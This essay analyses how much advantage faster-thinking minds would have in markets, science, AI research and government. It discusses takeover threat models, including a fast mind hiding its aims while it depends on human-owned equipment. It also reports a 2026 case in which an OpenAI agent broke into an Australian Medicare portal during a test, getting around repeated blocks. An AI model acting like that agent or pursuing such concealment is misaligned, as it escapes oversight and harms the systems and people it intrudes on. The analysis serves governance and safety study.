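Under rules that American regulators introduced in 2013 and made permanent in 2022, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. A companion rule keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. For large companies the band is usually 5%, so a half-second swing of 0.8% does not trigger a pause.

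Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt on four days in March 2020. On one of them, March 16, the index still closed down 12%. The bad news about the pandemic was real, and a pause can correct only a fall caused by a temporary lack of buyers.

### Did fast trading make markets cheaper?

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that investors pay much less to trade than they did when people traded on exchange floors. *When Finance Meets Physics*, whose author sat on the boards of two stock exchanges, argues that fast market makers and arbitrageurs clearly make markets more efficient, and that programs that trade on news help prices reflect it sooner. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has brought clear improvements overall.

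But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The defense is therefore convincing as a case for replacing people with computers, but much less convincing as a case for the later race for speed. A price that reflects news ten microseconds sooner has little value for anyone who uses prices to decide what to build or buy. *When Finance Meets Physics* itself describes the spending on ever faster links as an arms race.

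### What carries over to fast minds

The clearest parallel is that slow investors can still own assets and profit from them. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares outside a race loses about 53 pence to latency arbitrage, and may then hold the shares and collect dividends for 20 years. Speed gives the fast firms a small cut of each transaction, but no claim on the shares. A person at ordinary speed could likewise own part of an economy run by fast minds, as long as the law kept protecting property.

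People who leave offers open are most at risk. If a person makes an offer in the evening and reviews it eight hours later, a kilo-em has had 11 subjective months to find out whether it has become a bargain. Slow parties that deal with fast ones would do better to make offers that expire quickly, or tie the price to something that updates automatically.

The comparison fails where it relies on the programs being narrow. A sniping program reacts to price changes and does little else. The firm's human staff lobby against batch auctions or design new kinds of contracts, and they think no faster than the regulator. A fast mind could do the lobbying and design work itself, at its own speed.

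Traders also share a venue that records who came first. In the London study, a single clock timed every message. The order is already harder to establish across several exchanges. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) charts half a second in which successive trades from different exchanges appeared in the market-wide record at the same moment. Fast minds could deal with one another anywhere, including in places with no record that a slower party could inspect.

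Finally, traders answer to human authorities that can undo what the programs did. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges canceled the trades at the most extreme prices. The London regulator could demand every message. Aquilina and colleagues could take about three years to turn those messages into a first draft because the firms would still be running much the same races at the end. Kilo-ems would experience those three years as 3,000, which would give them time to abandon the practice under investigation and invent many others.

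## Whether speed alone lets a mind outmaneuver humanity

Trading programs use their speed for one narrow purpose, and slower investors lose only pennies to them. A mind with the full range of human abilities could use a speed advantage in politics, research or war, and some writers think speed alone would let it defeat anyone slower. Others reply that winning takes experiments, construction and other people's cooperation, which don't go faster just because someone thinks faster.

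### Years of thought between moves

The best-known argument for the power of speed is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which puts humanity in the position of the fast mind. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second. After a month and a half people have received a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and the next grid doesn't begin for ten years. Scientists use the time to work out what sort of world the first one might depict. The second grid confirms one of their theories, and by the third they understand much of that world's physics. The senders are slow, rather dim aliens who seem to be running our universe as a simulation. Over many generations people learn how the aliens think, gain access to their network and get one of them to build machines for humanity's use. The aliens suspect nothing, because what takes humans half a billion years takes only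 three days in the aliens' world.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case with a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who hardly seem to move. He asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI systems think and act ten million times faster than people, so people seem like plants or rocks to them. Critch finds this more persuasive than describing a specific disaster, because listeners respond by thinking of a way to prevent that particular one. His figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, which is a poor guide to the speed of whole minds, but the argument doesn't depend on a ratio that high. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film slows people down only about 26 times.

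At k = 1,000, a fast mind opposing a committee that meets once a week has 19 subjective years between meetings. It can spend them studying everything the members have published, preparing a reply to each decision they might make, and checking its own plans for mistakes. It never has to make a mistake for lack of time, even in conversation, where a half-second pause gives it more than eight minutes to think. It could also talk to about a thousand people at once and give each its full attention.

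Poor information would reduce this advantage without removing it. Another reader of Critch's article imagined a war in which one side has a perfectly secure room for its meetings but gets only four days for every year the other side gets. Few generals would accept a speed disadvantage of about 90 to 1 in exchange for that security.

Yudkowsky's story, however, illustrates what a large, brilliant and fast civilization could do, and is weaker evidence about speed alone. The fast side is an entire planet with an average IQ of 140, while the aliens are dim even at their own pace. The speed difference is also far beyond what any emulation could reach, since half a billion years in three days is a ratio of about 60 billion. At k = 1,000,000, a mind watching ordinary video would have nine hours between frames, compared with ten years in the story.

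### What thought can't find out

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. A bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 ideal bits could be enough to single out one theory from a million, but human scientists need vastly more. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame.

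A mind can come up with theories by thinking, but it often needs a new measurement to choose between them. For example, a mind watching webcam footage of a falling apple might think of Einstein's theory of gravity as one idea among many. But near the Earth's surface, Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the apple differ by less than one part in a billion, and a webcam measures the apple's position to about one part in a thousand. However long the mind studied the footage, it would learn almost nothing about which theory was right.

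The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A fast mind could simulate a cell at high speed but would still have to check the results against real cells, which would grow no faster than they do now. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that mice need time to reproduce and that people can take a lifetime to fall ill.

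Kelly was responding to a prediction that a new AI would master protein folding within hours and build advanced nanotechnology within days. The AI system AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins, so thinking fast about existing data can achieve more than he suggests. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of AI researchers, each better than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asks what else they would need. More thought may add little to a science with too little data, just as hiring more pilots adds little to an air force with too few planes.

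He guesses at a tenfold speedup in biology, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. In some of his examples, progress was slow because nobody had thought of the next step. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, now a standard gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. In other examples, the experiments themselves are slow. Growing cells can take weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years.

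Amodei thinks the speedup could be more than tenfold. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years of progress in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold speedup. The length of the period matters because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a cure takes five year-long experiments, each based on the results of the one before, it can't arrive within a year. In ten years, researchers could complete thousands of such projects in parallel.

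More data helps only a little with chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow until they spoil the forecast. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, and expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. But researchers would have to compare the new tests with the old ones before trusting them, so even a shortcut takes calendar time to establish.

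Having to wait for experiments limits a fast mind less in a contest than in science. It can outmaneuver people without discovering new physics if it can use existing legal rules, money and software better than they can. Its opponents also have to wait for their experiments, and then they need more time than it does to think about the results.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about adding processors, and it applies equally to faster thinking. Let f be the share of a task's time that a person at normal speed spends thinking, and suppose that the rest takes as long as ever. A mind with speed ratio k then finishes the task sooner by a factor of

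S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

| Share of the task that is thought | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 |

If a project takes a hundred days and 90% of that time is thought, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) cuts the thinking to about two hours, but the other ten days remain. Raising k to a million saves only about two more hours, so for most practical tasks it hardly matters whether a ratio of millions is feasible.

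A tenfold speedup can still decide a contest. If two rivals start the same ten-year project and one works ten times faster, it finishes nine years before the other.

The formula also underestimates what a fast mind could do by planning better, because it treats f as fixed. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thought and ten rounds of experiments that last 36.5 days each. At k = 1,000, it takes just over a year. If the fast mind instead thinks ten times as much as a person would, and this lets it learn enough from two rounds, the project takes 106 days, which is about 34 times faster than at human speed. The number of rounds it can save depends on the subject, because careful thought can eliminate badly designed experiments but not those whose results nobody could have predicted.

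Hanson thinks that fast minds alone would add little to economic growth. His forecast that the economy would double monthly depends on factories that can quickly duplicate themselves. If a subjective year costs the same at any speed, running emulated minds faster doesn't increase the amount of thinking a given budget can buy. An economy whose factories took a year to duplicate themselves couldn't keep doubling much faster than once a year, however fast its engineers thought.

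### Slow machines and dim light

Moving existing machines faster takes disproportionately more energy and power. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot arm that moves 100 times faster needs 10,000 times the energy for each movement. It has to deliver that energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power, and most machines would break long before reaching that speed.

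Smaller machines are a better solution. Let L be a machine's length, v the speed of the signals inside it, and K its sluggishness, in seconds of delay per meter of length. The time from a command to the response is then

(2/v + K) × L.

Sandberg measures a machine's response delay in processor cycles, which is the delay multiplied by the clock rate (his formula divides by the clock rate, apparently by mistake). If a one-meter arm takes a tenth of a second to respond, the delay is 300 million cycles for a processor running at three billion cycles a second. The signal's travel time accounts for only about 30 of those cycles. The delay is proportional to the machine's size, L, so a similar machine a thousand times smaller would respond in a thousandth of the time.

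Small machines that work faster can help a fast mind more than extra thinking speed can. For example, a task might be 50% thought, 49% handling materials and 1% waiting for a chemical reaction. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) but uses ordinary machines finishes this task only about twice as fast. If its machines also handle the materials 1,000 times faster, it finishes about 91 times as fast.

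Small, fast machines are less practical for large jobs. A machine a thousand times smaller in every dimension handles about a billionth of the mass at a time. Even if it works a thousand times faster, matching the large machine would take a million of them. Such machines might suit the assembly of tiny devices, but building a dam with them would be much harder.

Fast minds also have trouble seeing. Suppose each pixel of a camera collects 10,000 photons during an ordinary video frame. Because photons arrive at random, the count varies by about its square root, which is 100, or 1%. A camera that takes frames a thousand times faster collects ten photons per pixel, with an error of about 32%. At a million times the speed, almost every pixel in every frame is black. The fast mind can add its dark frames together, but it then gets roughly the same picture as the slow camera, and no sooner. To see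 more, it needs brighter light or more sensitive equipment.

Decisions have to wait for evidence too. An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. According to Sandberg, electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. Faster processors have since made the decision more sophisticated, but the unit still has to wait until enough of the crash has happened. A fast mind that acts before the evidence arrives is guessing, and its opponents can sometimes do better by waiting.

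### Fast helpers on the other side

Critch's film shows people without computers, but a fast mind would also face whatever fast programs or minds its opponents had. The fastest firms in London's trading races usually beat one another by only microseconds. Similarly, a mind at k = 1,000 has no extra time between moves against another at the same speed, however slow the people behind them are.

Fast helpers can narrow the gap in speed, but only if they are loyal and free to act, and trusting them with decisions is difficult. If a person has to review each reply first, the helper loses weeks of its own time, while an opponent that doesn't need permission can keep acting. People could avoid some of the delay by setting rules in advance, as stock exchanges do, but the opponent would then have plenty of time to look for a situation the rules didn't cover.

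### Fifty times the speed or fifty times the staff

AI research is an especially important case because a fast mind that succeeded at it could become better as well as faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
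|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median for leading AI companies | A mix, as if a leading company had expanded rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

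AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 10 million chips and 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people. The researchers get 50 years of working time in each calendar year, but each chip seems 50 times slower to them. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the AIs think at most about 17 times faster than people.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match all of SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so it should make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp is crippled but expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why more speed should stop helping much just at human speed. Aliens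 who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same comparison, and would be wrong to conclude that thinking at human speed would hardly help.

Extra speed helps much more than extra staff in this comparison. People in a larger staff get in each other's way and duplicate work, so economists often assume that multiplying staff by n has the same effect as multiplying speed by n raised to some power below one. With a power of 0.4, a pessimistic estimate that apparently comes from studies of software teams, 50 times the staff would accomplish about as much as the original staff working five times faster. To allow for this, Greenblatt and Lifland gave SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, not a fiftieth. They assumed a power of 0.7 for that step and 0.3 for the step up to AutomatedCorp, so each change in staff has the same effect as changing speed by a factor of about three.

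Amdahl's law gives an idea of how optimistic the guesses are. If the whole gain came from thinking 50 times faster, thinking would have to take up 92% of research time for research to go ten times faster, and 97% for it to go 20 times faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year to human staff, who need time to get started. A critic commenting on the article made a more basic objection, arguing that SlowCorp would flounder because the field's methods suit a different balance of labor and computing. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but only a week to use them, and a normal large training run takes longer than that. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed methods to match, and might do much better. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part doesn't show how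 much AutomatedCorp would gain.

Other critics think a shortage of experiments would hold AutomatedCorp back. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing used in research had grown more than ten-millionfold in 12 years without either labor or computing becoming useless. But the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments researchers could run at close to full size may not have risen much. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and one critic doubts that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. AutomatedCorp could respond by aiming for a smaller model and running many experiments near that size. By one estimate in the discussion, this would initially set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could make up if it then advanced 20 times faster.

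The comparison makes large speedups hard to dismiss out of hand. Its weakness is that it treats human speed as an arbitrary point on a scale, although researchers can measure whether labor or computing currently limits their progress.

### AI research in 2026

Some of those measurements now exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of time from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) for every workday of their own. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as quickly as such figures. It predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies. It also predicts that computing power may hold progress back more as other bottlenecks shrink.

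*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally harmful, a small percentage cut in computing does about 1.4 times as much damage as the same percentage cut in staff. This comparison is rough because the answers are hypothetical and headcount is not the same as speed, but it suggests that labor is not the only bottleneck.

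OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a research task without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

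Suppose a researcher's work consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents instantly did the 46% they can finish alone. The other 54% would take as long as before, so the work would go only 1.85 times as fast. This estimate is crude because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, and researchers may hand over the tasks that suit agents best. But it shows that making today's agents faster would achieve less than making them succeed more often.

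Original ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they developed ideas for its November successor in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights, and another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

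Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models were fast and had a budget for experiments, so they seem to have lacked judgment about which ideas to pursue. One technique is a small sample, though, and the result doesn't refute Greenblatt and Lifland, whose AutomatedCorp has AIs as good as the best human researchers. It does suggest that AIs became fast before they became that good at research.

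### How much waiting different fields require

Thinking faster helps most with work that rarely has to wait for anything outside the mind. The waits in the table are only examples.

| Field | What takes calendar time | Example of a wait | Subjective wait at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Long computations | 1 hour | 42 days |
| Software | Tests, and faults that appear only in use | 8 hours | 11 months |
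| Persuasion | People's replies and changes of mind | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Biology | Cells, animals and patients | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| AI research | Training runs | 1 month | 82 years |
| Manufacturing | Construction and deliveries | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Mathematics comes closest to pure thought. A mathematician at k = 1,000 could do a career's work in about two weeks, limited mainly by the difficulty of the problems. Mathematical results alone give little power over other people, but they can matter a great deal in fields such as cryptography.

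Most software development is nearly as fast, because programs can test other programs. Faults that depend on users are an exception. A fault that appears on average once per year of use takes about a year to find with one user, or about a day with 365. A fast mind could find internal faults quickly, but would need many testers or a lot of calendar time to find those that depend on users.

Speed is a mixed advantage in persuasion. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, and people may need weeks to change their minds or years to trust someone. A fast mind can prepare every sentence with care and learn from a thousand conversations in the time a person takes for one. But the people it talks to can also tell each other what it said, and a promise to do something next year can't earn their trust by being kept until then. Speed therefore helps more when one conversation settles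 the matter than when people first want to see a record of good behavior.

In biology, the waits get longer as the work moves from cells to patients. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thinks two months or so would have been enough. He expects AI could shorten the whole process to about a year for a drug that works very well. Even then, a mind at k = 1,000 would wait about a thousand subjective years.

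Manufacturing matters most to a mind that wants to depend on no one, because such a mind needs chips, electricity and machines to make more of both. It could design a chip factory in days, but people, or robots built for ordinary work, would need years to build it. Until the factory was running, the mind would depend on equipment that people own and can switch off. It might keep their cooperation by paying them well or hiding its aims, but every month of construction would give them another chance to discover those aims.

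## Legislatures, courts and elections with much faster subjects

A government that rules over fast minds has to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out its decision, and each step takes calendar time. Recent AI laws give an idea of how long this can take. SB 53, California's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, took 265 days to go from proposal to statute, according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's lawmakers passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December with significant changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

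| Process | Calendar time | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from proposal to enactment | 265 days | 73 years | 726 years |
| RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | about 18 months | 150 years | 1,500 years |
| A lawsuit with appeals (illustrative) | 3 years | 300 years | 3,000 years |
| A US president's term | 4 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the enforcement powers of August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 530 years | 5,300 years |

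Some lawsuits take much longer than three years. Oracle sued Google over the Java programming language in 2010, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2021. At k = 1,000, the time between the two would be more than 10,000 subjective years.

Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible for work after a few subjective centuries. At k = 1,000, those centuries pass within months, so none of the minds working at that speed when a president took office would still be working at the end of the term. More frequent voting would help only a little. Schneier (2025), in *Reimagining Democracy*, describes systems in which voters lend their votes to representatives and can take them back at any time, so the count might change every day. At k = 1,000, daily counts would still be 2.7 subjective years apart.

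According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if technology had advanced ten times faster over the past century while people stayed the same, it would have been as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same arithmetic, a legislature with subjects at k = 1,000 would in effect be awake for one minute a day.

### Steering by old information

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that open when computers speed up and people don't. A *cybernetic gap* is a difference in speed between a process and its controls. For example, a regulator might learn of a fraud only after the money has gone. An *ethical gap* is a difference in speed between a process and the people who decide what it should aim for. A legislature might still be debating whether firms may delete short-lived copies of their workers when the firms have already deleted billions of them. Faster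 reports would help the regulator, but the legislature would still need time to work out what it wanted.

Sandberg compares slow control to steering a boat. Someone who reacts too late turns too far, then turns too far the other way, and the boat swings from side to side. A standard model from control theory shows how much delay is too much. Let x be the size of a problem that grows at rate a when left alone. The government pushes back with strength b, but it bases its response on what it saw a time τ ago:

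rate of change of x = a × (x now) − b × (x a time τ ago)

If b is less than a, the response is too weak to catch up. If b is too large, the government keeps responding after the problem has gone and causes the opposite problem. The range of values of b that work narrows as the delay grows, and no value works once aτ reaches 1.

Suppose a type of fraud grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, which doubles it about every 17 months, and the government's figures are 18 months old. Then aτ is 0.75. The government can control the fraud only if each year it removes between 50% and 75% of the amount shown in those figures. If the figures were nine months old, the range would be 50% to 179%.

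Speeding up everyone involved in the fraud multiplies a by k. At k = 2, aτ is 1.5, and the government loses control. To keep aτ below 1, the government would have to respond within a year at k = 2, a week at k = 100 and 17.5 hours at k = 1,000. If the government sped up by the same factor as its subjects, τ would shrink as a grew, and aτ would stay the same.

The limit applies to a government that only reacts. A government that forecast the fraud's growth and allowed for measures already on their way could in principle cope with a longer delay. But errors in the forecast grow as fast as the fraud does. Over 18 months they roughly double at k = 1, grow 1,800-fold at k = 10 and grow by a factor of about 10³² at k = 100. A real fraud would run out of victims before it grew that much, and the government's response would come after it had ended.

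A human-speed legislature could handle problems that unfold in calendar time as well as it does now. Rivers flood, bridges rust and epidemics spread among biological people at the same rate however fast the legislature's subjects think.

Many problems fall in between, because they grow partly through thought and partly through construction or slow people's decisions. If Hanson is right that an em economy would double every month, a problem that grew only as fast as the economy would have a growth rate of about 8.3 a year, and the government would have to respond within 44 days. That deadline is much easier to meet than 17.5 hours, but it is still a sixth of the time California took to enact SB 53.

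### From a hacked portal to the prime minister's office

A government's delay has several parts, which can be measured in a case from 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next. The agent was not an emulation and has no single speed ratio, so the last column gives the delay as a community of kilo-ems would experience it.

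| Stage | Calendar time | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach (June 19) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by August 12) | up to 54 days | 148 years |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs the portal (September 10) | at least 29 days | 79 years |
| From the email to the moment the agency's staff saw it | 35.5 hours | 4 years |
| From then until the prime minister's office heard | about 7.5 days | 21 years |
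| Whole delay | 92 days | 252 years |

Little of this delay came from slow thinking by officials. Even officials who thought infinitely fast could have saved only the government's nine days, about a tenth of the total. OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back over billions of agent runs, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its own systems missed it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the second stage, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*, OpenAI then wrote to a public inbox that attracted hoaxes and that the agency checked once a day.

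The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, although it did read internal program files and write a small test file to the server. But the government didn't know about the breach, so it could not have chosen to wait on those grounds.

New reporting laws deal with only part of such a delay. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's law gives them 15 days. Both allow 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

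| Deadline | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 72 hours | 300 days | 8.2 years |
| 15 days | 4.1 years | 41 years |

New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it. If OpenAI had been under New York's deadline from August 12, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, and under California's, 14 days sooner. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before that. (In fact, both laws require reports to a state office, not to foreign governments, and a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Medicare breach probably falls outside them.)

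Developers can shorten the first stage by watching their agents as they work, though this requires monitoring programs as fast as the agents.

### Fast councils under a slow constitution

Human governments already have layers that change at different speeds. In Sandberg's example, a constitution changes slowly, and laws, policies, social norms and fashions each change faster than the one before. A community of kilo-ems could add a layer by electing a council that also ran at k = 1,000. A council that met once a subjective week would meet every ten calendar minutes. In subjective time, it could respond to the fraud in the earlier example as quickly as today's governments respond to ordinary fraud.

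Keeping the constitution up to date would be harder. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times in about 237 years. Kilo-ems live through 237 years in 87 days, so if they needed amendments as often, slow voters would have to approve one roughly every three days. Otherwise the constitution would have to last for thousands of subjective years without an amendment.

A short constitution might manage that. It could protect slow people's lives and property, limit who may control the computers, and leave everything else to the council. But someone must judge whether the council obeys it. If a human-speed court takes three years to strike down a law, the council's subjects will have lived under that law for 3,000 years. Sandberg warns that when the gap between layers grows too large, the upper layer no longer controls the lower. He suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis,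 when regulators did not understand the new financial instruments. One remedy is to add layers in between, such as a court at k = 30 that reviews the council and answers to a human-speed court. Each court would face subjects only about 30 times faster than itself, although at k = 30 the fraud would still require a response within 24 days.

### Rules that act by themselves

An automatic rule, such as a stock exchange's circuit breaker, reduces τ almost to zero because people make the decision in advance. Sandberg points out that its usefulness depends on the trigger. The rule should act whenever something is wrong and only then, and few measurable triggers achieve both. The Medicare agent got around repeated blocks. A rule that stopped any agent after its third refused request might have ended the attempt within seconds. It would also have stopped many harmless agents that had followed outdated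 links, and missed any agent that got in on its second try.

Automatic rules are best for routine decisions with clear criteria, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a license. Sandberg sees two dangers in relying on them more widely. Officials and citizens may stop understanding how the government reaches its decisions, a situation he calls "algocracy", following the philosopher John Danaher. Governments may also come to prefer fast, simple routines to slower methods that need judgment, because the routines look efficient. Automatic rules also close only the cybernetic gap, since they can enforce a policy within a millisecond but don't update it when their subjects' lives change.

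### Fast officials and judges

If officials were ems too, they could exercise judgment at their subjects' speed. A lawsuit between kilo-ems that lasted three subjective years, with a kilo-em judge, would take about 26 hours of clock time. But 20 hours of testimony from biological witnesses would still take 20 hours, so disputes between fast and slow parties would speed up less.

Courts would also have better evidence. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, and that these copies could clarify what someone knew or intended. For instance, a court might question a copy of the defendant saved just before the alleged crime.

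Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more workable among ems, partly because a ruler can run faster than everyone else. A ruler who ran eight times faster than the citizens would have eight subjective days to prepare for each of theirs. This improves control but weakens accountability, because the citizens are now slower than their ruler, as a human legislature is slower than fast subjects.

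One of Hanson's remedies is a "safe". The ruler and a wary citizen each make a short-lived copy, or *spur*, and put it in a sealed computer. There, the ruler's spur explains a secret decision to the citizen's spur. The computer outputs only a yes or no, and the spurs end. The citizen learns whether their copy approved of the decision without learning the secret. Police spurs could similarly search private records and report only legal violations. Biological people can't copy themselves, so they would have to trust someone else's spur.

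Fast officials also age quickly. A kilo-em official would become inflexible long before a four-year term ended, while a term of 20 subjective years would end after about a week. A court could instead restart the same judge from a stored copy for every case. The judge would never grow old, but could learn from earlier cases only by reading about them. A criminal who won once could also use the same argument on the same judge again.

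### Betting on policies

A government can also get fast advice without giving up the decision. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters set goals through elected representatives, who would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it. Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100. Traders bet on next year's value in two markets, one that applies if a policy passes and one that applies if it does not pass. If prices settle at 62 and 58 respectively, traders expect the policy to raise welfare by four points. The government adopts the policy and cancels every bet in the market that assumed it would not pass.

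This suits a society whose minds run at different speeds, because voters' aims usually change more slowly than circumstances do. Slow voters could revise the measure every few years while fast traders updated the prices every second. Fast traders would win money from slow ones, but slow people could use the prices without trading.

If bets pay out on a yearly measure of welfare, kilo-em traders would wait 1,000 subjective years for their result, and many of them would have retired by then. They could sell earlier, but then they would be betting partly on what later traders will believe. Measuring welfare every calendar day would reduce the wait to 2.7 subjective years, but a policy whose harms take a decade to appear would still look harmless until then. The representatives would also have to decide whether a kilo-em's year counts for as much as a person's year or a thousand times more, and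 voting raises the same question.

### Votes by subjective time

Hanson writes that giving each em one vote "works badly", and the cost of running ems explains why. Suppose a city has a million biological people, 10,000 kilo-ems and five million retired ems that run at a thousandth of human speed.

| Group | Speed ratio k | One mind, one vote | Votes by subjective time | Votes by square root of k |
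|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 biological people | 1 | 16.6% | 9.1% | 67.8% |
| 10,000 kilo-ems | 1,000 | 0.2% | 90.9% | 21.4% |
| 5,000,000 slow retirees | 0.001 | 83.2% | 0.05% | 10.7% |

If each mind gets one vote, the retirees win easily. At the illustrative prices used earlier, running all five million of them costs about $5 million a year, the same as running five kilo-ems. Anyone with that much money could create them and take over the city.

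Hanson considers speed-weighted voting feasible. A kilo-em would get 1,000 votes, a person one, and a slow retiree a thousandth of a vote. In *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion about democracy among ems, one commenter gives a reason for such weights: a four-year government lasts 40 subjective years for an em at k = 10. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) similarly complain that elections today give no extra weight to people with a stronger interest in the result. Holding elections more often would not remove the difference, because a kilo-em would still live 1,000 times as long under each winner as a person does.

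But the subjective length of a resident's stay is a poor measure of their stake in some decisions. A vote on flood defenses matters more to people whose homes might flood than to ems who could send themselves to another city in seconds.

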